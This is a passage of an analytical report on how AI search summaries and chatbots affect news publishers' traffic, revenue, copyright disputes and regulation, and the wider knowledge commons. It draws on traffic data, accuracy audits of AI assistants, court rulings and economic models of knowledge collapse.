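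Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Chartbeat puts the fall at 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for those with more than 100,000. Its chart labels these as year-on-year changes, while *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the same figures as losses over two years.

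Press Gazette, a British trade publication, has a longer series for large American sites, based on estimates of visits instead of software on the sites. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, found that monthly visits to the 50 biggest fell 37%, from 4.9 billion in July 2024 to 3.1 billion in July 2026. Visits from search fell 42%. But July 2024 was an extraordinary month for news, with an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Compared with July 2023, when the same sites had 4 billion visits, the fall is a little over a fifth. However, the list may understate the losses, because it covers the 50 biggest sites of July 2026 and so omits any that shrank enough to drop out.

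*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charts American visits to top news sites, using data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. Visits peak at about 68 million in November 2024 and end at 47.6 million in August 2026. These cannot be monthly totals for all the sites together, since the New York Times alone had 406 million visits in July 2026. They may be averages per site. Press Gazette's total averages 62 million for each of its 50 sites, and a longer list would have a lower average. The 30% fall can be used whatever the unit, though it starts from the month of a presidential election.

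Some of the disagreement about Google arises because people compare shares with counts. Search referrals were 19% of traffic at 565 American and British news publishers in July 2025, about the same as in early 2019, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. A site's search share also stays steady if its total visits fall from 100 to 70 and its search visits fall from 20 to 14. The 19% includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, which had overtaken ordinary search as a source of visits. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views by the third quarter of 2026.

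Chatbots send very few readers to news sites. Tobitt found that services such as ChatGPT and Claude supplied an average of 0.4% of visits to the 50 biggest sites, and more than 1% at only two, Reuters and The Hill. Applying that average to the sites' combined 3.1 billion monthly visits gives about 12 million visits a month from chatbots. The same sites had lost roughly 640 million monthly search visits since July 2024, so chatbots replaced about one in 50 of the lost visits.

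### Why readers stopped coming

AI answers in search results cannot directly account for most of the visits that large American sites have lost. Search supplied 32% of visits to Press Gazette's 50 sites in July 2024 and 30% in July 2026. At those shares, search visits fell from about 1.57 billion to 0.93 billion, which is just over a third of the 1.8 billion visits lost. The calculation is rough because the shares are averages across sites of different sizes, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

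Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because fewer people were typing in a news site's address or searching for it by name well before AI answers spread. Tobitt mentions the continuing move to social media and individual creators. Visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by individual writers, rose by 179% in three years, so some readers have switched news sources rather than given up news.

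Business Insider shows how hard it is to tell how much lost traffic is due to AI. Its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it then cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But that period began seven months before ChatGPT appeared and two years before AI Overviews reached all American users. Google also changes its ranking rules several times a year, and a site can lose much of its search traffic after a single change.

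Chartbeat's data seem to contradict Clarkson-Bennett, since Southern reports that direct visits, internal clicks and "dark social" grew as Google referrals fell. Dark social means visits from emails, apps and private messages, which arrive with no record of their source. Part of this growth may be only in the share of page views, not the number. Internal clicks rose from 38% of page views at news sites in 2024 to 41% by the end of 2025. If total page views at those sites followed the network's, which fell from 7.64 billion to 7.19 billion a week, internal clicks barely changed, going from 2.90 billion to 2.95 billion a week.

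AI could also be reducing direct visits. Someone who first found a newspaper through Google may never get into the habit of opening its home page, and people may ask a chatbot for the day's news instead. Neither effect would be counted as a lost search referral. But direct visits were falling before chatbots existed, so AI can have caused only part of the decline.

The forecasts use short stretches of data. Britain's Association of Online Publishers studied eight large publishing groups and found that Google Search referrals fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) extends that rate to the third quarter of 2027. The arithmetic is right, since ten such falls would leave 48% of referrals, but one quarter is a weak basis for a trend. Chartbeat's 40% annual fall equals about 12% a quarter, which would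 halve referrals in less than a year and a half. *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* (University of Oxford) describes a survey of 280 media leaders, who expected search referrals to drop by 43% over three years.

### Clicks with and without an AI summary

Pew Research Center's July 2025 study used browsing records from 900 American adults, who made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked an ordinary link after 8% of the searches with a summary and 15% of those without. They clicked a source inside the summary after only 1% of the searches that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of the searches with a summary and 16% of those without. Abu-Fadel's article applies the 1% to all 68,000 searches, but Pew calculated it only for the 12,593 that had a summary, so it amounts to about 126 clicks.

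Google objected that Pew's searches were unrepresentative. A more serious problem is that Google chooses which searches get a summary. Pew found summaries on 8% of one- or two-word searches and 53% of searches with ten or more words. People who type the name of their bank nearly always click a result, and people who ask how long to boil an egg often don't, with or without an AI summary. Some of the gap in click rates, 8% with a summary and 15% without, would exist even if Google had never written one.

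Pew's figures still give a rough idea of how much AI Overviews could have done. Suppose the whole gap is their effect, and count clicks on links inside the summary too, so that 9% of searches with a summary lead to a click and 15% of those without. If s is the share of searches with a summary, the overall rate is:

clicks per search = s × 9% + (1 − s) × 15%

| Searches with a summary | Searches that lead to a click | Change from no summaries |
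|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| 18%, as in March 2025 | 13.9% | −7% |
| 50% | 12% | −20% |
| All | 9% | −40% |

On these assumptions, summaries would have to spread from no searches to every search to cut clicks by 40%. They were already common by July 2025, when the 40% fall in Chartbeat's data begins, so under these assumptions their spread can't explain all of it. News sites may have lost more than the average website, and AI Mode may send fewer readers than an ordinary results page. Some people also ask a chatbot instead of searching Google. Research described in UCLA Anderson Review finds that adopting a chatbot leads people to make fewer web searches.

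Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, tried to address the selection problem by tracking 300,000 search terms from March 2024 to March 2025 and comparing those that gained summaries with those that did not. Summaries reduced clicks by 34.5% to 54.6%, according to PPC Land's *Media leaders expect 43% more traffic losses as AI reshapes journalism*. This method is close to a difference-in-differences comparison and gives better evidence than a single month's gap. The estimate would still be misleading if Google added summaries to the kinds of search where clicks were falling anyway.

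DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that Google's AI Overviews had cut its click-through rate, the share of people shown a link who click on it, by as much as 89%. That figure is a worst case from a company that was asking the regulator to act. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covered 5.47 million search terms for 53 brands and found that the decline in click-through rates had levelled off by early 2026. Those brands are clients of a marketing agency and may not resemble newspapers. Total clicks could also keep falling even if the rates for searches with and without summaries hold steady, because Google could show summaries on more searches.

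*Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which 41% of British consumers said they would click at least one news link in an ordinary Google search without a summary, compared with 37% in AI Mode and 26% in ChatGPT. The ranking is plausible, and Buttle thinks Google's model of search may give publishers more time to become less dependent on Google and its competitors. But people tend to overestimate how often they follow links, and the drop from 41% to 37% is far smaller than any that Pew or Ahrefs observed in real searches.

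Google's head of search, Liz Reid, says that total clicks from its search engine to websites have stayed "relatively stable". That could be true even if news sites lost visits, as long as other websites gained them. But the research firm SparkToro found that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. Google could settle the question by hiding AI summaries from a random sample of users and publishing the number of clicks they made.

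### How accurately AI assistants report the news

Readers who rarely open the sources depend on the answer being right. In December 2024 the BBC lifted its block on the crawlers of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity for a test. It asked the assistants 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew each subject graded the answers. They found significant problems in 51% of all answers, and factual errors in 19% of the answers that cited the BBC. Of the quotes attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article cited. In one error, Gemini said the National Health Service advised smokers against vaping as a way to quit, when the service recommends it.

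The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that the assistants gave in 14 languages in May and June 2025. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published that October, reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

| Problem | Share of answers |
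|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 45% |
| Missing, misleading or wrong sources | 31% |
| Major inaccuracies, including invented or outdated details | 20% |

The headline figure of 45% overstates how often the assistants got facts wrong. About a fifth of the answers contained a major inaccuracy, and many of the others counted in the 45% had the facts right but credited them to the wrong source or to none. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources. The other three assistants averaged about 35%.

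The graders worked for the organisations whose stories the assistants were using, so they knew the material, but their employers were also in dispute with AI companies over the use of those stories. They did not grade summaries by human journalists, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed. Much stronger models have replaced the ones they tested, so the 2025 percentages are probably too high for current assistants. The problem with sources may last longer, because it depends partly on which publishers let an assistant read their articles. An assistant blocked from a newspaper's site may rely on another outlet's rewritten version and credit that instead.

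When an AI answer credits a story to the wrong site, the publisher that reported it loses money as well as recognition, because the few readers who click go to the other site. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, told the Reuters Institute that being cited can strengthen a publisher's position in commercial negotiations, even when it brings little traffic. A publisher can't use citations this way if the assistant leaves out its name.

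### Who AI companies pay

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Associated Press in 2023 and later signed others with Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, the Guardian and the Washington Post. The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal with News Corp, its owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. The Journal also reported that Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The companies have not published the contracts, and several cover both training models and showing articles in answers, so the price of each use is unknown.

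About 400 publishers, including CNN, Axios and the Washington Post, are in Google's pilot scheme for licensing news to its AI products, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarises a column in The Verge. Google is reportedly also testing payments for articles it uses in AI Overviews and AI Mode, on terms that remain private. The pilot is large for a licensing scheme, but the United States alone has thousands of newspapers. In the University of Oxford's survey, only about a fifth of media leaders expected substantial revenue from AI licensing.

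As with Australia's first bargaining code, the buyers choose whom to pay. They have mostly chosen large publishers with famous names, big archives and lawyers. A worked example shows how poorly these payments can match publishers' losses. Suppose each visit from search is worth 5 cents to a publisher, with 2 cents from advertising and 3 cents from subscriptions, because one visitor in 2,000 takes out a subscription worth $60. The falls in traffic are Chartbeat's figures for large and small publishers, treated as one-year falls, and the other numbers are invented.

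| | National site | Local site |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits from search, before | 15 million | 100,000 |
| Fall in search visits | 22% | 60% |
| Visits lost in a year | 39.6 million | 720,000 |
| Income lost in a year | $1.98 million | $36,000 |
| Licence fee | $5 million | None |
| Gain or loss | +$3.02 million | −$36,000 |

The national publisher gains much more than it loses. The local one loses $36,000 a year, a large part of a reporter's salary, which is serious for a newsroom with two or three reporters. Yet that sum is tiny for an AI company. Compensating 1,000 such sites would cost $36 million a year, less than News Corp's deal is reportedly worth. Negotiating 1,000 contracts is the expensive part, so small publishers would probably need to sell through a collective, as songwriters do for radio play.

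The result depends heavily on the value of a visit. If a visit were worth 15 cents, the national site would lose $5.94 million and the fee would no longer cover the loss. A licence fee also doesn't replace the new subscribers a publisher needs as old ones leave, and the buyer can decline to renew. The company paying the fee may not be the one that took the readers. Amazon's fee to the Times, for example, does not compensate the newspaper for searches that end on Google's results page.

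### What the courts have decided

An AI company can copy an article when it trains a model on the text, fetches the page to answer somebody's question, or reproduces some of the wording in its answer. Publishers have sued over all three, and a company could win on training and lose on the others.

American judges have disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted work without permission is fair use. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to build a competing research tool. That June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm. He added that in many cases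 training without permission would be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. News publishers cannot expect the same rate for their articles, because the settlement concerned pirated copies and covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Registration entitles an owner to fixed damages without proving a loss. A daily paper may publish 50 articles a day, and few local papers have registered theirs. The Copyright Office introduced a simpler group registration for news websites only in July 2024, after AI companies had copied much of the web.

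The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed its main copyright claims to go ahead, and the court has joined the case with others, including one by Alden's newspapers. Several publishers, including Condé Nast, the Guardian and Forbes, are separately suing the Canadian company Cohere. In November 2025 a judge let them pursue the claim that Cohere's summaries copied too much of their articles' wording and structure.

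Those rulings allowed the claims to continue without deciding them. The claim about summaries relates most closely to publishers' loss of readers, but it is difficult to win because copyright protects the way a reporter tells a story, not the facts in it. If a newspaper spends three months discovering that a mayor took bribes, anyone may repeat the discovery in other words. The Supreme Court gave news agencies some protection in 1918, when it stopped the International News Service from selling fresh stories taken from the Associated Press, but later courts have narrowed that rule so much that little of it remains. An AI answer that states the facts in different words may therefore be legal even if people read it instead of the article.

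Publishers have also tried competition law. They argue that Google uses its control of search to obtain articles for AI Overviews without paying, since a publisher that refused would lose its place in the search results. Abu-Fadel reports that Judge Amit Mehta dismissed such claims from Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, and from the education company Chegg. Mehta also rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. By late October 2026, American courts had given publishers no remedy against AI Overviews, though a copyright claim would raise different questions.

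### Blocking crawlers or charging them

Publishers can try to block AI companies' crawlers. Reuters Institute research found that by the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's. Blocking has a greater downside now, because some crawlers fetch pages for live answers, and a site that blocks them loses its chance of being cited. Eeman suggests blocking paid articles and leaving free ones open. Some publishers have also blocked the Internet Archive, which damages the public record, as described earlier.

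Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. When an AI company's crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with a code meaning "payment required" and a price. If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price, Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the AI company and passes the money to the publisher. This lets a small newspaper set a price without negotiating a contract.

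If a publisher charges an AI company each time it fetches a page, the income depends on how often the company has to fetch it. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about a story, and the publisher loses six visits worth 5 cents each, or 30 cents, because of the answers. If the assistant fetches the page for every question at one cent a time, the publisher receives $1 and is better off. If it fetches the page once and keeps a copy, the publisher receives one cent. Charging for each answer would solve this, but only the AI company knows how many answers it has given.

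Pay per crawl also works only with crawlers that identify themselves and companies that cannot get the same facts free from another site. It does not reach Google, the company that matters most to many publishers, because Google uses the same crawler for its ordinary results and AI Overviews. A publisher that blocks or charges that crawler risks disappearing from search. A separate setting, Google-Extended, lets sites keep their pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models, but it does not affect AI Overviews. By July 2026, some large publishers were considering leaving Google altogether, according to *Search Growth Slows, Publishers Weigh Leaving Google* (Southern, 2026).

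### Britain's rules for Google

Britain has forced Google to separate the two. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose rules on companies it designates as having "strategic market status", meaning lasting and substantial power in a digital market. The CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025 and, on 3 June 2026, imposed the rules set out in its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

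Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI Overviews, AI Mode and its AI products outside search, and it may not rank them lower in ordinary search results for doing so. It must explain how it uses their content in AI features and attribute it properly. It had until 3 December to comply, and three more months to add controls over single pages, according to CMA (2026). Until those page controls are in place, a publisher can choose by directory, the part of a website under one address. A newspaper with separate directories for investigations and sports could withhold its investigations and leave its sports reports available.

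The opt-out right does not cover articles already in Google's models. Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove them, PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports. Publishers outside Britain should benefit too, because Google said it would offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026). A second set of rules, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), obliges Google to rank results by objective criteria, including in its AI features.

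The rules do not require Google to pay publishers, but the CMA expects them to strengthen publishers' bargaining power because Google will offer something for articles it can no longer take. This reasoning holds for publishers as a group, but a publisher that withdraws alone has as little leverage as it had in the Australian and Canadian disputes over links. Google can write its summary from rivals' reports of the same event, and the summary still appears above the withdrawn publisher's link without citing that publisher.

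An outlet with an exclusive story is in a better position, because if it withdraws, Google has no other source for an answer. Much original local reporting is exclusive, at least until another site rewrites it and leaves its own pages open to Google.

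## How far the comparison between the internet and AI holds

Craigslist took newspapers' advertisers without using any of their reporting, but AI companies need the reporting. Britain's rules for Google deal with this use of reporting. People who see AI as a new kind of threat usually start from this difference, then add that nobody is accountable for an AI answer and that change is coming faster than it did with the internet. AI also differs from the internet in that it can cut the cost of the institutions' own work, which could help them.

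### AI systems built from the institutions' work

Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues argue in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) that generative AI would not exist without the digital commons. They mean the open forums, encyclopedia pages, digitised books, computer code and scientific papers that companies use to train their models. Volunteers, libraries and archives collected and corrected much of this material. The companies now use it to answer questions that people used to take to those volunteers and libraries.

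Publishers and technology companies reused other people's work before chatbots existed. American editors reprinted each other's stories in the 1840s, Microsoft built Encarta on an encyclopedia sold in supermarkets, and Google showed Wikipedia's text in its search results. Creative Commons' *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026) describes AI as speeding up problems that open knowledge already had.

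Unlike Craigslist, AI companies continually need new material. Craigslist could keep running after every newspaper in its cities had closed, but a chatbot cannot report yesterday's council vote unless somebody recorded it. This gives AI companies a reason to keep their sources in business, but a weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that covering a state's politics costs $20 million a year and is worth $8 million to each of five AI companies. The coverage is worth $40 million to them together, twice what it costs, but no company would pay for it alone, and if one did, the other four could repeat the facts for free.

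### Answers without an accountable author

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between being able to give the reasons for a belief and merely getting it from a reliable source. A resident who reads a sewer contract can explain why the price is too high, while one who asks a chatbot may get the same correct answer but be unable to defend it at a council meeting. Hila argues that language models pass on information whose reasons other people worked out earlier. If most people stop working through reasons, fewer will notice when the source is wrong.

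Most newspaper readers also took the news on trust, and Wikipedia has no single author to hold responsible. Hila's claim that models only pass on what people have already justified is now too strong, since AI systems can find new mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line. Outside mathematics, the more lasting difference is how mistakes get corrected. When a newspaper prints a wrong figure, one correction reaches anyone who looks up the story. A chatbot's mistake appears in a private conversation, and the next person to ask may get a different one. But the company that runs the chatbot is easy to identify, so a legislature could make it responsible for errors.

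### The speed of the change

Readers and contributors have left some institutions much faster since 2022 than they did in the internet's first decades. The table shows the declines described earlier as average yearly rates.

| What fell | Period | Total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of printed Britannica sets | 1990 to 1994 | 56% | 19% |
| American newspaper jobs | 2005 to 2024 | 75% | 7% |
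| Visits to American public libraries | 2009 to 2023 | 50% | 5% |
| New questions on Stack Overflow | November 2022 to September 2026 | 99% | 71% |
| Google Search referrals to publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 40% |
| Wikipedia's human page views | 2024 to 2025 | 8% | 8% |

These figures measure different things, and a site can lose referrals much faster than it loses staff. Britannica's early collapse also shows that, even before the web was in common use, a product could quickly lose its customers to a close, cheap substitute. Wikipedia lost readers only slightly faster than American newspapers lost jobs.

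Speed matters most for policy. Australia passed the levy in 2026, seven years after its competition regulator reported on Google and Facebook. Over seven years, a newspaper losing 7% of its income a year would keep 60% of it, while a publisher losing 40% of its search visits a year would keep less than 3% of them. Nobody knows whether referrals will keep falling at that rate, but if a government takes as long to act on AI as Australia took to act on platforms, publishers may close before it can help them.

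### Cheaper reporting, cataloguing and checking

The internet removed the cost of printing but hardly changed the cost of original reporting. AI can reduce that cost. With it, a reporter can get a transcript of a recorded council meeting in minutes, or search a 400-page contract for one clause. Noroozian and colleagues expect AI to improve the descriptions in large digital collections and to translate them for new readers.

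AI could save archives a lot of time on cataloguing. Suppose an archive has 50,000 photographs without descriptions, and a cataloguer needs ten minutes for each. The job would take one person about 8,300 hours, or nearly five years. If AI drafts each description and the cataloguer checks it in two minutes, the job would take about one year. The time saved depends on the quality of the drafts, because catching a plausible but wrong name takes longer than filling in an empty field.

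For a newsroom, the saving would have to make up for lost income. The local site in the earlier example lost $36,000 a year when its search traffic fell. If it employs three reporters at $60,000 each, AI would have to save a fifth of their time to be worth as much. The site could use that time to publish more, but it would still be $36,000 short. It could recover the money by cutting staff and publishing the same amount as before.

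AI also makes it easier for people who check nothing to produce text, as Wikipedia's volunteers have found. It therefore helps most where the person checking has the original document at hand and chooses what to check.

### The argument that AI erodes institutions by design

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) think such savings do harm. They posted their paper, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026 for the UC Law Journal. The revised abstract keeps the draft's main claims, including that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

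Hartzog and Silbey distinguish institutions from organisations. A newspaper is an organisation with staff and a budget, while journalism is an institution, a set of shared norms that guide how the staff behave. One of those norms is telling the truth, which newspapers practise by checking facts and printing corrections. They argue that an institution lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence, and that it adapts because people in recognised roles take responsibility for decisions, argue about the rules and train their successors.

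Next they look at what AI systems invite people to do. They call these built-in invitations "affordances", a term from the study of technology, and argue that three of them weaken institutions:

- People hand over tasks that need skill. Experienced staff get out of practice, newcomers never learn, and somebody has to repair the machine's mistakes.
- People hand over choices. This removes the points at which somebody might have objected, and hides who was responsible.
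- People deal with machines instead of one another. They lose the personal ties that teach them to handle disagreement and give them a common purpose.

Their example of a useful objection comes from Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. They conclude that AI does this damage when people use it as intended, so good intentions will not prevent it. An institution that cannot adapt and has lost public trust will eventually fail.

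Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that they measure AI against how institutions ought to work, in an abstract that appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* In a review on the legal site Jotwell, Paul Horwitz repeats Perlman's example of a person who cannot afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect AI help is no help. Horwitz also reports that Perlman drafted much of his response with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and that Perlman's school has embraced AI enthusiastically.

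The effect of AI on local news also depends on what it replaces. An AI summary of a council meeting may be useful in a county with no reporter, where it replaces nothing. But if a newsroom lays off its council reporter and relies on the summaries instead, it loses someone who could have asked the mayor a question. Hartzog and Silbey's argument fits the newsroom much better than the county.

Horwitz accepts much of their account of institutions but thinks AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun. He points to 2020, when the New York Times' opinion editor lost his job after a revolt by reporters who, under the paper's traditional divisions, had no say over the opinion pages. The Colorado Sun is a less contentious example. Its young reporters lost the chance to learn beside an editor because the newsroom had no office, not because of AI.

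Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but wants the word "Generative" in its title, because he thinks its critique applies to current methods, not every possible kind of AI. The 2025 draft, however, also covers predictive systems such as facial recognition. The paper's remedies are modest, and Horwitz finds them generic. In *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, an interview on the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss the contrast between the sweeping diagnosis and the incremental proposals, and the case for AI tools built for a particular institution. If such tools can avoid the harm, the fault is in the design of present systems, and "death sentence" is too strong.

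The paper mostly gives reasons to expect harm rather than measurements of it. Researchers could test the claim about expertise by comparing newsrooms that adopted AI at different times, as the Craigslist studies did with cities. They could count the junior reporters each newsroom trained and the corrections it printed.

### A model of shrinking knowledge

Economists have given a similar worry a mathematical form. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community whose members have to make decisions. Daron Acemoglu is a Nobel laureate in economics. The model rests on four assumptions:

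- A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. The details of the case are useless without the general knowledge.
- Studying a case teaches a person about that case and, as a by-product, adds a little to everyone's general knowledge. People ignore the second benefit when they decide how hard to work, because it goes to others.
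- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI gives advice about the particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely the community understands the world at a given time. It changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + contributions) + d

Contributions grow with people's effort and with the number of people who pool what they learn. The pace at which the world changes is d. Suppose d = 0.1 and the stock is 5, in invented units. If people contribute 5 each period, the right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, or 1/5, so the stock stays at 5. If AI advice leads people to halve their effort, contributions fall to 2.5 and the next stock is 4.3. If effort stayed at that level, the stock would settle at about 3.9.

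But studying a case is less useful when people know less about the subject in general, so they cut their effort again, and the stock of general knowledge falls further. Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut back when the reward for effort falls. Halving the reward cuts effort to a quarter if the elasticity is 2, and to a sixteenth if it is 4.

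Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value is 4. In the model, if an already low stock falls to a hundredth of its size, the reward for effort falls to about a tenth of its previous level, and the effort needed to keep the stock steady falls to about a ten-thousandth.

| Elasticity | Effort people still make | Effort needed to keep the stock steady | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | The stock recovers |
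| 4 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | Borderline |
| 6 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/10,000 | The stock shrinks towards zero |

Below 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of knowledge but does not create a trap. Above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and the more accurate the AI is, the more knowledge the community needs at the start. Beyond a certain accuracy, no starting amount is enough, and the AI's advice becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it. People's welfare at first rises with the AI's accuracy, then falls.

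In the model, better pooling of what people learn raises both knowledge and welfare, and lets a community tolerate more accurate AI. MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, lists public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as ways of pooling in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). Libraries, encyclopedias and newspapers also pool knowledge, so the model gives a reason to protect them. But the gains diminish in very large communities, where growing from a million people to a billion raises the accuracy they can tolerate only about as much as growing from a thousand to a million.

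The stock of general knowledge also never falls to zero if AI discovers such knowledge itself, though more accurate advice still reduces it. If AI also improves pooling quickly enough, the result can reverse. Effort varies less where training is compulsory, so the danger is smaller in professions such as medicine.

The model's weakest point, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, is that nobody has measured the elasticity, or how strongly effort responds to reward. Total collapse requires an elasticity above 4, at which halving the reward would cut effort by more than 93%. Collapse therefore looks unlikely in most fields, though the stock of general knowledge could still shrink at lower elasticities. Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may spend the time AI saves them on harder problems, which could add to general knowledge. They note that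 Stack Overflow's decline may partly reflect reasoning that moved to private chats and company wikis, which the public cannot read.

The model also leaves out teaching between generations, which never overlap. Robbins objects to this in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* and thinks including older people would change the model's main results. Some other models have less bleak outcomes. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models human skill, AI skill, the size and quality of an archive, and demand for AI answers. Depending on conditions, knowledge grows, stagnates, rebounds, oscillates or collapses. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which easy copying from an AI leaves a population no better off, unless people go back and learn for themselves when a copied answer fails.

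Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator first suspend AI advice until people have rebuilt the stock of knowledge, and then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi call this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government ordering a medical assistant to give patients worse advice. Better pooling of knowledge would be much easier to defend.

### Open questions about the digital commons

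Noroozian and colleagues drew up five questions at a workshop organised by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The earlier cases answer parts of them.

| Question | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will people stop adding to the commons as chatbots meet their needs? | Almost completely on Stack Overflow, with little sign of it among Wikipedia's editors |
| Will resistance to AI crawlers close the open web? | Hundreds of news sites try to keep out the Internet Archive |
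| How can standards, licences and laws express what host organisations want? | A draft vocabulary exists, but companies could ignore it |
| What will machine-written material do to open collections? | It gives Wikipedia's editors more to check; the long-term effect is unknown |
| Who should pay for supplying data to AI companies? | Wikipedia bears most of its own costs and sells a faster service to some companies |

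The last question is difficult even for people who agree that AI companies should pay. A newspaper can sign a contract and receive a fee, but Noroozian and colleagues point out that a commons has no single owner who could accept payment.

### A levy on AI companies

In *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025), Paul Keller of the European think tank Open Future looks for ways to fund the whole information ecosystem instead of paying individual creators. He argues in Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* that copyright licensing alone cannot repay the commons, because AI companies also use public domain and openly licensed works. A levy avoids this problem because a government can charge a company without working out who owns each page.

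*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British policy proposal, includes a levy on "major training events and high-volume inference". Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The money would go to copyright owners and the creative industries. Charging for use matters because a company could avoid a charge on training alone by training its models in another country.

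The closest precedent for an AI levy is Australia's 2026 levy, which already covers AI summaries in search engines but not stand-alone chatbots. An AI levy would probably meet the same trade pressure from Washington. It would also need a rule for dividing the money. If it raised £20 million a year, it could pay for 400 local reporters at £50,000 a post, more than twice as many as the BBC scheme employs. If the government divided the same sum among copyright owners, large publishers and record companies would probably receive much of it, and Wikipedia might receive nothing because its volunteers have let everyone use their work. A fixed formula like Norway's would protect individual recipients from ministers, but a later parliament could still abolish the levy or spend the money on something else.

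### Compulsory and collective licences

The British proposal combines its levy with a compulsory licence. Commercial training on copyrighted works without a licence would infringe copyright. A company could get a licence by negotiating with owners or by paying the levy. An owner who objected apparently could not refuse a company that paid the levy.

Collective licensing is usually voluntary. Owners authorise one organisation to sell permission for all their works and share out the income. The main benefit is less paperwork. If 1,000 local publishers each negotiated with five AI companies, they would need 5,000 contracts. With a collective, they would need 1,000 membership agreements and five licences.

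Canada's arrangement with Google is the closest precedent, because one company pays a single sum and a non-profit divides it among hundreds of newsrooms. The Canadian auditor found that some publishers had overstated their staff to get more money. An AI licence could avoid headcounts by paying for each use of an article, but only the AI company knows how often it uses one. The British proposal therefore also requires companies to disclose their data sources in a form that auditors can check.

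Neither type of licence covers facts, because copyright does not protect them. Licences would therefore pay publishers more reliably for their archives than for future reporting.

### Library rights to archive and analyse digital works

Noroozian and colleagues want technical standards that distinguish AI crawlers from search and archiving crawlers, so that a site can block AI crawlers without blocking the others. Others want changes in the law. Klosek, for example, has suggested that Congress revisit a bill that would have stopped publishers from using contracts to remove libraries' copying rights.

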